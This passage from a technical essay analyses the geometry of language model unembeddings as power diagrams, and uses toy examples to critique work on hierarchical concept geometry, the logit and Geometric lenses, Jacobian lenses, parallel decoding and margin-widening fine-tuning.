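where a is the average vector of the background tokens and q is their average squared length. The first term measures how similar the word is to the parent. The second term depends only on the length of the word's own vector, so it is the same for every parent. A word with a short vector gets a boost under "animal", "plant" and "event" alike.

The second term can easily outweigh the first. Suppose A is the parent in the toy model. A short token at (0, 0.5), perpendicular to A, has a score of −0.125 before the subtraction. A long token at (3, 3), which points much closer to A's direction, has a score of −3. The subtraction changes both scores by the same amount, so the unrelated token still scores higher. Even in a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, ‖w_k‖² varies about 1.4 times as much from token to token as w_j · w_k does.

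This could explain the results for Gemma-3-270M without any hierarchy. The background tokens come from the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments, punctuation and other scripts. If common English words have shorter vectors than these tokens, nearly all of them will pass, whichever parent we choose. This difference in length would also explain why the smallest models have some of the highest scores, even though a larger model should encode at least as much about animals. This is only a possibility until someone compares the lengths.

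Length matters even more for deciding which of two words is the parent. Subtracting the two scores gives

S(j → k) − S(k → j) = ½(‖w_j‖² − ‖w_k‖²) + 2(b_j − b_k)

In a model without biases, "animal" therefore dominates "dog" more than "dog" dominates "animal" exactly when "animal" has the longer vector. The dot product of the two vectors affects both scores equally, so it can't be used to tell which word is higher in the hierarchy.

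General words are often more frequent than specific ones, so a link between vector length and frequency could look like a hierarchy. In models like GPT-2, where rare tokens have longer vectors, the score would tend to put rare, specific words above general ones. It would tend to do the opposite in models like OLMo-1B, where length mostly rises with frequency.

A vector's length may also carry meaning. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) compares a vector's squared length with its information gain, the KL divergence of the vector's associated word distribution from a baseline. The relation was roughly linear for the contextual embeddings of RoBERTa and Llama 2, with lengths measured from a reference vector. If unembedding vectors behaved similarly, a specific word such as "poodle" would tend to have a longer vector than "animal", and the domination score would get their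 order backwards.

A matched control could separate these explanations. It would pair each animal word with a word from outside the category that has about the same frequency and vector length, then check which of the two "animal" dominates more. The length term would then cancel, so only similarity to "animal" could make a difference. To test the direction of dominance, a second comparison would take parents and children of equal frequency and count how often the parent has the longer vector. A share well above one half would be evidence that length encodes generality as well as frequency.

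### Park's coordinates

Lengths and angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so a claim about either needs a reason for preferring one choice. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) use the causal inner product from their earlier work. This rule for measuring lengths and angles must make two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other.

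In practice, they obtain it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g_i = C^(−1/2) (w_i − m)

where m is the average of all the unembedding vectors and C is their covariance matrix. Subtracting m removes the effect of adding the same vector to every row of W. The matrix C^(−1/2) then removes the effect of stretching or shearing the hidden space. The dot product of two whitened vectors is therefore the same in every version of a model that differs only in these respects.

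This is a good solution to the problem of arbitrary coordinates, but not the only one. The average and covariance count every token equally, including tokens that almost never occur. Weighting tokens by frequency would give different lengths and angles that are just as stable.

Whitening also changes the domination score, even though it leaves the probabilities at every hidden state unchanged. In the toy model, the squared lengths of A, B, C and D become 2.64, 2.41, 2.88 and 0.07, so C's vector is now the longest instead of A's. The score of A over D falls from 1.375 to −0.02, so A no longer dominates D. The score of B over D rises from −0.125 to 0.12, so B now dominates D.

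### Meaning or high dimensions?

In whitened coordinates, Park and colleagues derive a geometric signature of hierarchy. If p is the vector of a parent concept such as "animal" and c is the vector of a child such as "mammal", then

p · (c − p) = 0

In Park and colleagues' theory, the vector for a child concept is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular one. They also represent categories as polytopes, shapes with flat sides, with one concept at each corner. They tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet.

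Golechha and colleagues ran the published code on groups of words that should not show this geometry, including five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These nonsense categories produced similar right angles and polytopes. So did real animal categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

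Their explanation starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular. With six tokens, a to f, we could declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a "lant", a kind of blegg. If each token vector has length 1 and each concept is the average of its tokens, the blegg vector's dot products with itself and with the lant vector are both 1/3. Their difference is 0, so the hierarchy equation holds even though we made up both categories. (Their write-up adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which gives a difference of −2, but the argument works with averages.) Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but the cosine between two random vectors in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B is typically about 0.02, so the result should hold approximately.

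A member of Park's team replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the criticism. They objected that the plot of joy and sadness lacked a necessary vector estimate, and they described new controls.

In the first, each child had a randomly chosen parent, and the right angle disappeared. This is because p · (c − p) equals −‖p‖², not zero, when p and c are perpendicular to each other. High dimensions alone therefore do not produce the signature.

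The second control shuffled the words but kept every child group inside its parent group, and the right angle reappeared. Sharing words is enough to produce it, as in the blegg example. The third control estimated parent and child from separate halves of the data, so they no longer shared words. The right angle then disappeared for shuffled words but remained for real ones.

This last result is the strongest evidence that the signature is related to meaning. Mammal words that were not used to estimate the "animal" vector still extend about as far in its direction as the average animal word. Golechha acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better, but was still concerned about using these coordinates to steer models.

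There is less evidence that the polytopes are meaningful, because in thousands of dimensions nearly any handful of categories will form the corners of a polytope, just as random vectors do. One commenter repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of a polytope may therefore still be informative.

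Meaningful geometry can also arise without a special mechanism for hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduced the right-angle pattern with a model based only on which words appear near each other. The paper's other signatures of hierarchy also appeared in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, with and without whitening. "Dog" and "cat" share many contexts with each other and with "animal", and such statistics may be enough to arrange the vectors in a hierarchy.

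The same explanation fits the classifier results of Ma and Wolfinger. A classifier trained on a few dozen words can sort new words far better than chance, so unembedding vectors do contain information about categories. Cells still precisely describe which token a model predicts. But Ma and Wolfinger's experiments have not established that the power weights add information about meaning beyond what the vectors' directions, lengths and frequencies provide.

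## Reading earlier layers through the output cells

The output layer defines cells only for the final hidden state. But the vectors that pass between earlier layers have the same number of entries, so we can also multiply them by W and see which token scores highest. Researchers call this the logit lens, after a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. It labels an earlier vector with the output cell it would occupy if the remaining layers did nothing.

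Near the end of the network this is a fair approximation, because each layer only adds an update to the vector and few updates remain. Further back, it can give the wrong token. Suppose the toy model, without biases, has one more feed-forward block before its output layer. The block turns an earlier vector x = (x₁, x₂) into

h = x + max(0, x₁ − 1) · (0, 4)

We can leave out the final normalization, because an RMSNorm with equal gains would not change which token has the highest logit. At x = (2, 1), the logit lens gives A, since A's logit is 8 and B's is 2. The block then adds (0, 4), so the hidden state becomes (2, 5) and B has the higher logit, 10 to 8.

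### Results by layer in a Qwen model

Brett applied the output matrix to vectors from many depths of the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B-Base. At each position he computed a "virtual" margin and a penalty that grows as the margin shrinks. He compared this penalty with the model's final loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the last layer gives the actual next token.

At layers 4 to 20, the virtual margins were near zero and the penalty did not correlate with the final loss. Their Spearman correlation was −0.29 at layers 24 to 28 and 0.836 at layers 31 and 32.

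A positive correlation means that small margins go with poor predictions, as we would expect at the end of the network. A negative correlation means that positions with small virtual margins tend to be ones the model eventually predicts well. Brett concludes that many vectors that lead to correct predictions are still ambiguous at layers 24 to 28, and that the last layers turn them into clear decisions.

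The correlation of −0.29 is weak, but because it is negative, a large virtual margin at these depths is a mildly bad sign. An earlier vector can lie deep inside the cell of a token that the model does not eventually choose. In the toy example, the virtual margin at (2, 1) is 6 in favour of A, but B wins. Brett warns that the virtual logits do not come from a classifier that the model uses at those layers.

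The near-zero margins at layers 4 to 20 are also hard to interpret, because Brett does not say whether he normalized the vectors first. Without normalization, a short vector has a small margin regardless of its direction. The lack of correlation shows that the output cells are a poor guide to these layers of this model, but the vectors may still contain plenty of information about the next token in another form.

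### Pulling the cells back

We can also run the remaining layers and label each earlier vector with the token that ends up with the highest probability. These labels divide the earlier space into regions, and the remaining layers map each region into one output cell.

In the toy example, the block adds nothing where x₁ is at most 1, so there the regions match the output cells. Where x₁ is larger, the block changes the hidden state to (x₁, x₂ + 4x₁ − 4), and A and B tie on the line x₂ = 4 − 2x₁. The wall between their regions therefore rises along x₂ = 2x₁ to (1, 2), then falls along the second line.

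The bend makes the regions nonconvex. The points (0.5, 1.5) and (2, 0.5) both lead to B, but the block maps their midpoint, (1.25, 1), to (1.25, 2), where A wins by 5 to 4.

The power diagram survives in pieces. Wherever the remaining layers act as h = Mx + c, with a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector c, the logit of token i is

ℓ_i = (Mᵀw_i) · x + w_i · c + b_i

This has the form of an output layer with new vectors and biases, so within each piece the regions are those of a power diagram. To the right of x₁ = 1, B's new vector is (8, 2) and its new bias is −8, although the output layer has no biases.

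Ma and Wolfinger prove that a whole transformer splits its earlier spaces into such pieces when the input is a single token and the activation functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A lone token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so each attention block multiplies the token's vector by fixed matrices. The feed-forward blocks are piecewise linear, and adding or chaining piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function. Ma and Wolfinger picture all the regions that lead to the same output cell as a tree, with the cell as its root.

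Their definition gives each linear piece a single label, which is not quite right. The half-plane left of x₁ = 1 is one linear piece, but it contains vectors that lead to A, B and C. To give each part one label, we have to divide the pieces further along the walls of the output cells.

### Where real models depart from the theorem

Most current models use smooth activation functions such as GELU or SwiGLU. Ma and Wolfinger replace each of these with a ReLU network that imitates it closely on a given dataset. If the error is small enough compared with the margins, the imitation predicts the same tokens on that data. But many different ReLU networks would work, and each has its own linear pieces, so the pieces are not a property of the original model. Labeling the vectors doesn't require linear pieces, because running the original layers gives every vector a winning token. The only difference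 is that the walls between the regions can curve.

For smooth models, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a matrix, the "detached Jacobian", that reproduces the model's output for one particular input. The matrix changes with the input, so this method does not yield flat-walled regions either.

RMSNorm only rescales a vector. In a model without biases, the output cells are cones, so the final normalization leaves the vector in the same region, as Ma and Wolfinger argue. But their argument does not account for the normalization before each block. Most models normalize the input of every block and then add the block's output to the vector at its original length, so the longer the vector, the less the block's output can turn it.

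The effect appears if the toy block instead normalizes x to a vector n of length √2 and adds (0, 2n₁) to x. Both (1, 1) and (3, 3) have n = (1, 1). The first becomes (1, 3), where B wins by 6 to 4, and the second becomes (3, 5), where A wins by 12 to 10. The wall between the two regions passes through about (1.41, 0), (2, 2) and (3.14, 4.71). These points do not lie on a line, so the wall is curved even though the block has no activation function.

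The theorem still holds with rotary position encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are. Ma and Wolfinger point out that this encoding affects only how much attention goes to each position, and that when there is only one token, all the attention goes to it.

Attention between tokens is the largest departure. In real text, each position also draws information from earlier positions, so the same vector can lead to different tokens in different contexts. Ma and Wolfinger split each attention update into what the position would receive if it attended only to itself and a remainder, Δ. In their picture, a vector flows within one tree until Δ carries it into another region, which may belong to a different tree.

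Suppose we add an attention step before the block in the first toy example. The vector's attention to itself adds nothing, and the context adds Δ = (−1, 0). This moves the vector (2, 1), which would otherwise lead to B, to (1, 1). The block adds nothing there, and A gets the highest probability.

### The Geometric Lens

Ma and Wolfinger turn this picture into a method for labelling any vector inside a model, the Geometric Lens. It works as follows:

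1. Run the model on the whole text, and take the vector at the chosen position and layer.
2. From that layer on, set the position's attention to itself to 1 and its attention to all other positions to 0.
3. Run the remaining layers and the output layer.
4. Read off the token with the highest logit.

For the toy vector (2, 1), the result is B. The logit lens gives A, and the model also outputs A once the context has moved the vector.

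Ma and Wolfinger compared the Geometric Lens with the logit lens and with Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a run on another prompt and uses the predicted next token as the label. On "The capital of France is", Patchscopes gave "Paris" from about layer 6 of Phi-2's 32 layers. The logit lens and the Geometric Lens reached it at around layer 24 or 25. Only the Geometric Lens had an earlier stage, at around layers 20 to 25, where "Paris" without its leading space, a separate token, ranked first.

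Ma and Wolfinger infer that the model first retrieves the factually correct candidates and only later picks the one that fits the sentence. However, the late layers may need the rest of the sentence to choose between the two tokens, and they can't access it under the Geometric Lens. Ma and Wolfinger do not claim that the switch occurs with every model and prompt.

### Swapped city names

A larger test used distracting prompts. One describes an invented world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks the model to complete a sentence about which city the Louvre is in. The swap does not involve Paris, so the answer is still Paris, but the models named one of the two swapped cities more than 90% of the time. Ma and Wolfinger had GPT-5.5 write 100 facts about each of Paris, London and Berlin, and put a similar distraction before each fact. They took the token that each lens gave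 at layer 20 as the model's answer. The table gives the share of correct answers for the three cities in that order.

| Model | Normal output | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.56, 0.31, 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.03, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.07, 0.52, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.39, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.61, 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.32, 0.01, 0.24 | 0.41, 0.03, 0.29 | 0.41, 0.06, 0.50 |
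| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.36 |

On average across the 12 comparisons, the Geometric Lens recovered the true city in 38% of cases, Patchscopes in 21%, the logit lens in 15% and the normal output in 4%. The Geometric Lens tied with Patchscopes on Paris in Gemma-2-9B, although Ma and Wolfinger write that it beat both Patchscopes and the logit lens in every comparison. On Paris in Phi-2 it led by a single prompt. Its lead elsewhere was often large, especially on Berlin.

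The choice of layer may have favored the Geometric Lens. Ma and Wolfinger picked layer 20 because this lens had tended to give factually correct tokens at layers 20 to 25 in their earlier examples. The other lenses might do better at other depths. Layer 20 is also about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B but less than halfway through Gemma-2-9B. A fairer comparison would use one set of prompts to choose the best layer for each lens and model, and another set to test it.

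Correct answers from the Geometric Lens are also hard to interpret. In the normal run, the later layers may copy "Lyon" from the prompt through attention. The Geometric Lens blocks that route, so it could produce "Paris" by preventing the mistake. In that case, the layer-20 vector still contains information that favours Paris, but the method is repairing the model's answer as well as reading the vector.

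A useful control would be a prompt in which Paris and Lyon have swapped names, so that the Louvre is in "Lyon". If the Geometric Lens still gave "Paris", it would be picking up the usual association between the Louvre and Paris, regardless of how the model had interpreted the story. Ma and Wolfinger do not report such a test.

### Is the label a ground truth?

Nobody can independently check what a vector from an earlier layer means, so researchers can compare lenses only indirectly. Ma and Wolfinger argue that the ground truth should come from the model's own regions, and that the Geometric Lens reveals it. Their method needs no training or settings and gives each vector exactly one label.

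But the logit lens also has these properties, and it often gives a different label. A third procedure, which keeps all the attention and lets the model finish normally, has them too. It gives every layer the same label, the token that the model outputs. This label is exact but doesn't show how the model got there. The three procedures measure different things about a vector, so a unique label from one of them is not enough to establish the vector's meaning.

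The Geometric Lens also runs the model under conditions that rarely occur in training. During training, only the first position in a text attends solely to itself, and its vector contains no information from other tokens. The lens applies the same restriction to vectors that already contain information from a whole sentence.

The lens also changes how strongly a position attends to itself. If the position normally gives itself a weight of 0.1, a weight of 1 makes its own contribution ten times as large. The part that Ma and Wolfinger call Δ therefore includes both the influence of other tokens and a correction for this excess, and the lens drops both. The later layers may respond to the resulting vectors in ways that have little to do with the normal run.

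Even a sensible label shows only what the isolated layers would output, not whether the layers in the normal run treat the vector as "Paris". Testing that would require changing the part of the vector that produces the label and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that they have not yet done such experiments. They also do not expect their lens to replace the others or to recover the correct token every time.

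### Lenses that need fitting

Ma and Wolfinger object to other lenses because their labels depend on something outside the model. The tuned lens fits a linear map plus an offset for each layer, which takes a large amount of text. Patchscopes results depend on the prompt, the model that receives the vector and the layer where it is inserted.

They also object to the tuned lens's goal of matching the final prediction at every layer, because they think earlier vectors can usefully encode something else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports such a problem on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps, where the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output.

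Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a vector at layer l would change the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect for each pair of positions. They average these matrices over about a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. They then multiply the vector at layer l by J and apply the final normalization and W.

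The Jacobian lens applies a fixed matrix J before the output layer, so token i's vector becomes Jᵀw_i, apart from the gains. The lens therefore divides each layer's space into a single power diagram. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix, and the tuned lens also has an offset, which adds a bias for each token. None of the three can reproduce the bent walls between cells that the network's own layers create.

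In the first toy example, suppose half of the earlier vectors lie on each side of x₁ = 1. The average Jacobian then turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 2x₁ + x₂). At (2, 1) the lens correctly gives B. At (0.5, 0.5) it also gives B, by 3 to 2, although the network itself gives A.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains when such an average should work. If the vectors at a layer follow a Gaussian distribution, J is exactly the slope of the best linear fit from those vectors to the average of the present and future final vectors. Two errors remain, one because the network is not linear and the other because real vectors are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both were larger at layers further from the output.

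Ma and Wolfinger write that they left the Jacobian lens out of their experiments because it depends on a sparsity level and its decomposition is not unique. Both objections apply only to an additional analysis in which Gurnee and colleagues express a vector as a sum of a few token directions. The lens's basic readout ranks all the tokens and has no sparsity level, so they could have included it in the comparison.

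A stronger objection is that the readout depends on which Jacobians are averaged. Gurnee and colleagues found that their results stayed qualitatively the same under several variations, including changes in the number of prompts. But Yan and colleagues report that averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made the lens significantly better at reading out the correct intermediate concepts.

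The Jacobian lens is supported by intervention experiments, which the Geometric Lens still lacks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens gave "Soccer" just before the answer. They replaced the vector's component along the lens's "Soccer" direction with an equal component along its "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

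In a further test, they split each concept's vector into a part built from 16 of the lens's token directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. The directions the lens picks out therefore affect the model's output, at least in the middle and later layers.

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. The growing errors that Yan and colleagues measured suggest that the lens is at least part of the problem.

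## Moving the boundaries

A hidden state can change cells because it moves or because a boundary moves. Training usually moves both, since it changes the output matrix W and the layers that compute the hidden states. The movement of the boundaries is easier to see if we first hold the hidden states fixed.

### Shifting and turning a wall

Suppose we raise token i's bias by δ. At every point of its old bisector with token j, token i now leads by δ. The logit difference changes by ‖w_i − w_j‖ per unit of distance across the bisector, so the new tie lies

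δ / ‖w_i − w_j‖

further into token j's side. The new wall is parallel to the old one, because w_i − w_j still points the same way. In the power diagram, r_i² grows by 2δ and the site stays put. Bisectors between other tokens do not move, so every hidden state that changes hands goes to token i.

In the toy model without biases, B's logit is 2 lower than A's at (1, 1). Raising B's bias to 2 moves its boundaries with A and C by 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45 each. A and B now tie on the line h₂ = 2h₁ − 1, which passes through (1, 1), and the point where the three cells meet moves from the origin to (0.2, −0.6).

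The same rise in bias moves the boundary between near-synonyms much further. If the vocabulary includes a token E with vector (3.9, 0.06), raising E's bias by 0.12 shifts its bisector with A by 1.03 but its bisector with C by only 0.02.

Adding v to token i's vector w_i changes its logit at h by v · h, which depends on h, and usually turns token i's walls. In a model without biases, every wall passes through the origin, so the walls can only turn about that point.

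The shortest change to w_B that brings B level with A at (1, 1) is v = (1, 1), which makes the vector (1, 3). The line where A and B tie turns by 18°, from h₂ = 2h₁ to h₂ = h₁. Both changes raise B's logit by 2 at (1, 1), but they differ elsewhere:

| Hidden state | Change in B's logit, bias raised by 2 | Change in B's logit, vector moved by (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +2 | +2 |
| (2, 2) | +2 | +4 |
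| (1, −1) | +2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | +2 | −2 |

Raising a token's bias never removes hidden states from its region, but changing its vector can. Here B's cone widens from 90° to 104°, but a slice of about 4° on the far side goes from B to C.

### Giving every cell a chosen size

Biases can also set the sizes of all the cells at once. In 1998, Franz Aurenhammer, Friedrich Hoffmann and Boris Aronov published a proof that for any fixed, distinct sites and any continuous distribution of points, some choice of power weights gives each cell exactly the share of the distribution we want.

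The resulting assignment also has the smallest average squared distance between points and their sites among all assignments with those shares. A power diagram gives each point to the site with the smallest squared distance minus weight, so it minimizes the average of that difference. All assignments with the same shares have the same average weight, so the one that minimizes the average difference also minimizes the average squared distance.

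To find the weights, let q_i be the share we want for token i, and consider the function

F(b) = average over x of max_i (w_i · x + b_i) − Σ_i q_i b_i

A small increase in b_i raises the maximum only at the points where token i wins. The slope of F with respect to b_i is therefore the cell's current share minus q_i. F is convex, so wherever all these slopes are zero, F is at its lowest and every cell has the right share. We can approach that point in small steps of size η:

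b_i ← b_i + η (q_i − current share of i)

To give each cell its target share of the distribution, we raise the bias of every underfilled cell and lower the bias of every overfilled one. If the sites are shops with limited space, a site's weight works like a discount that a half-empty shop increases and a crowded shop cuts. Mathematicians call this problem semi-discrete optimal transport because it moves a continuous distribution onto a finite set of points at the lowest total cost.

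### Drawing the random numbers first

An ordinary language model draws one token, adds it to the text and runs again, because the next token's probabilities depend on which token it drew. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* uses cells of prescribed size to train models that produce several tokens in one run.

These models reverse the order of the steps. For each upcoming position, the system first picks one of 512 fixed vectors at random, and the network then turns these vectors into tokens. Each position can attend to the vectors chosen for earlier positions, so the network can learn to predict which tokens those vectors will produce and pick a token that fits with them.

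In a given context, each vector must stand for one token, and a token with a probability of 10% must get about 10% of the vectors. The vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, and a power diagram divides them among the tokens. The diagram's sites are the rows of the output matrix, and its offsets act as biases. A fitting procedure adjusts the offsets separately at each position in the text.

Consider the toy model at h = (1, 1), with 16 directions spaced evenly around a circle in place of the 512 vectors. Multiplying the probabilities by 16 and rounding gives the target numbers:

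| Token | Probability | Target | Directions with all offsets at 0 | Fitted offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.821 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 0.111 | 2 | 7 | −4 |
| D | 0.067 | 1 | 2 | −2.8 |
| C | 0.0003 | 0 | excluded | excluded |

With the fitted offsets, B wins the directions at 135° and 157.5°, D wins the one at 180°, and A wins the rest. A system that picks a direction at random therefore outputs A 81% of the time. Because C is left out, D has a cell here, although it has none in the output layer. If C were included and all offsets were 0, C would win both directions that D wins in the table.

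The fitting procedure repeats the update

b_v ← b_v + τ (ln n_v − ln load_v)

where n_v is token v's target and load_v the number of vectors it currently holds. With τ = 1, the first update in the toy example would raise A's offset by 0.62 and lower B's by 1.25 and D's by 0.69. The real procedure uses soft loads, which split each vector among several tokens with a softmax at temperature τ, and gradually lowers τ.

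On average, the fitted shares differed from the rounded targets by less than 0.3%. That figure excludes the precision lost by using only the 128 most likely tokens and by rounding the targets. With 512 vectors, a token with a probability well below 0.2% usually gets none.

During training, the network computes ordinary next-token probabilities for a real text. The system then picks a random vector from the cell of the token that comes next in the text, and the network learns to recover the token from that vector. To generate text, the system draws vectors uniformly and checks the proposed tokens against the network's ordinary probabilities.

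An experiment with a model of 150 million parameters measured how much the shape of the cells matters. Counting the first token as always correct, the model correctly reproduced 1.46 tokens per run when the vectors carried no information, 1.74 when they divided up the vocabulary in an arbitrary order, and 1.85 with the power diagram. About 70% of the gain therefore came from giving the vectors any information, and the rest came from the geometry. Each figure comes from a single training run.

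The larger models were much faster than an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the fastest version answered 5.7 times as many questions per second as the ordinary model and got 32.6% right, compared with the ordinary model's 27.9%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, all three versions were 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast but scored between 45.1% and 48.1%, below the ordinary model's 48.2%.

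These speeds depend on a relaxed check that accepts any proposed token to which the network gives a high enough probability, so the outputs do not follow those probabilities exactly. Training also took more computing time, about 3.5 times as much for the version that scored 32.6% on GSM8K.

An earlier sampling method keeps the boundaries fixed and changes the density inside them. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) starts from the ordinary Voronoi cells of a model's token embeddings and spreads each token's probability over its cell, so the total in each cell is correct whatever the cell's size. If four tokens have equal square cells with an area of 4, a token with a probability of 0.6 could have a density of 0.15 throughout its cell, and one with a probability of 0.1 could have a density of 0.025.

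This turns a choice among separate tokens into a continuous landscape, which a simulated particle can explore by following slopes. Amini and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 write restaurant reviews about a requested type of food. The reviews matched the request better than those from three rival methods and were about as fluent and varied.

### Widening the margins of a trained model

Brett tried to move the hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B-Base away from the boundaries with 200 additional training steps. Each step reduced the sum of the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and an extra margin loss:

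total loss = ordinary loss + λ × margin loss

For the margin loss, he compared two objectives:

- Margin maximization rewards a larger gap between the two highest logits wherever the gap is below a threshold.
- The Fisher-distance objective considers pairs among the five most likely tokens. It scales their unembedding vectors to length 1, treats the difference between them as a step of the hidden state, and uses the Fisher matrix to estimate how much that step would change the probabilities. It rewards a large change, weighted by the product of the two tokens' probabilities.

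The table compares the top token before and after training at 256,577 positions. The median margin was originally 1.03.

| Objective | λ | Median margin | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin maximization | 0.1 | 1.29 | 16,358 | 5,716 |
| Margin maximization | 0.15 | 1.37 | 16,390 | 6,065 |
| Margin maximization | 0.3 | 1.57 | 16,680 | 7,910 |
| Margin maximization | 1.0 | 1.93 | 16,719 | 39,108 |
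| Fisher distance | 0.15 | 1.17 | 16,195 | 5,317 |
| Fisher distance | 0.3 | 1.22 | 16,256 | 5,298 |
| Fisher distance | 0.6 | 1.32 | 16,327 | 5,356 |
| Fisher distance | 1.0 | 1.35 | 14,912 | 4,994 |
| Fisher distance | 2.0 | 1.63 | 15,350 | 5,842 |

Up to λ = 0.6, both objectives corrected about 16,300 positions. With margin maximization, the number of predictions spoiled grew quickly, and at λ = 1 it was more than twice the number corrected. With the Fisher-distance objective, the number spoiled stayed near 5,300.

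Brett recommends the Fisher-distance objective with λ = 0.6. It raised the median margin by 28% and the share of correct top tokens from 47.1% to 51.4%, while the average score on six benchmarks stayed at 0.632. About 19% of all top tokens changed, and more than half of those changes replaced one wrong token with another.

Most of the improvement went to common tokens. Tokens that occur at least 100 times in the test text received 84% of the net corrections, although his accuracy figures imply that they make up only about 57% of the positions. Punctuation, symbols and spaces received 66% of the net corrections. At λ = 2, the share for common tokens rose to 92% and the share for punctuation, symbols and spaces rose to 75%.

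The median margin can widen without any boundary moving. Multiplying every original logit by 1.28 would raise the median by the same 28% without moving any hidden state into another cell. It would also leave about a quarter of the margins below 0.5, the same share Brett measured. The changed top tokens are better evidence that boundaries moved, but the margin loss may not have caused those changes.

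### Did the ordinary loss make the corrections?

The experiment has no run with λ = 0, which would show what 200 steps of ordinary training do on their own. Brett argues that comparing runs with different values of λ can replace this control. The ordinary loss has the same weight in every run, so if it were responsible for the wider margins, they would not grow with λ.

That argument works for the margins but not for the corrections, which hardly depend on λ. In the Fisher-distance runs, raising λ from 0.15 to 0.6 quadrupled the weight of the extra term but changed the number of corrections and the amount of damage by less than 1% each. The ordinary loss is the obvious candidate for the cause of such a constant effect.

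It is also the only part of the total that uses the correct answers. Margin maximization favours whichever token is already ahead, even if that token is wrong, so at any single position it works against replacing a wrong top token, although changing the weights for one position can affect others.

The Fisher-distance objective does not directly favour wide margins either. If only two tokens matter, with probabilities p and 1 − p and a cosine of ρ between their vectors, the formula for its reward simplifies to

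4 (1 − ρ) (p(1 − p))^(3/2)

For given vectors, this is largest when p = 0.5, where the margin is zero. At p = 0.9 it is only about a fifth as large. Turning the vectors apart can also increase the reward, which may be how the objective widened the margins, but Brett does not report how the vectors changed.

The corrected tokens support the same conclusion. Many are commas, full stops, quotation marks, "@" and "=". The test text comes from WikiText, which writes the hyphen inside a word as "@-@" and puts headings between equals signs. A model could learn these patterns in a few steps of ordinary training, and learning them would not help on the benchmarks, where scores stayed flat.

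Brett instead interprets the constant number of corrections as an upper limit. He thinks only about 6.4% of positions lie close enough to a better cell for a change in geometry to fix them, and that the other errors come from missing knowledge. The ordinary loss is a simpler explanation for the same number. It would also explain the 5,300 damaged predictions, with margin maximization adding further damage. A run with λ = 0 would test this directly, as would a run without the ordinary loss, which his published code now allows.

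The evaluation used the same text collection as the training. With one passage per step, the model trained on at most 200 of the 2,461 passages, so most of the test positions were not in its training data. But all the passages share a style and formatting, so the result does not show that the corrections would carry over to other kinds of text.

Training also updated the whole model. Qwen3.5-4B-Base uses one matrix for both input and output, so each step changed the walls, the hidden states and the input vectors together. A run that updated only a separate output matrix could show how much of the effect comes from moving the walls. All the results come from one model and one random seed, apart from one trial on an instruction-tuned version. In that trial, net corrections were again concentrated in common tokens, while predictions of capitalized words, such as names, got slightly worse.

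### Skills lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one task, such as maths problems, can make it worse at others. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* explains this loss as hidden states moving across cells. According to its theory, a narrow set of examples makes certain features of the text appear together so often that the model merges their directions in hidden space. On other text, one of these features then activates the rest, which pushes the hidden state towards the wrong token.

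The last step of this account is simple algebra. If fine-tuning moves the hidden state by Δh and leaves the output layer unchanged, token k overtakes the correct token y when

(w_k − w_y) · Δh > ℓ_y − ℓ_k

where the logits on the right are those before the move. In the toy model, let A be the correct token at (1, 1), where it leads B by 2. A move of (−0.3, 0.5) contributes 2.2 on the left side, so B overtakes A by 3.0 to 2.8. A move of (0.5, 0.3) has the same length but increases A's lead to 3.4. The direction of the move therefore matters as much as its size.

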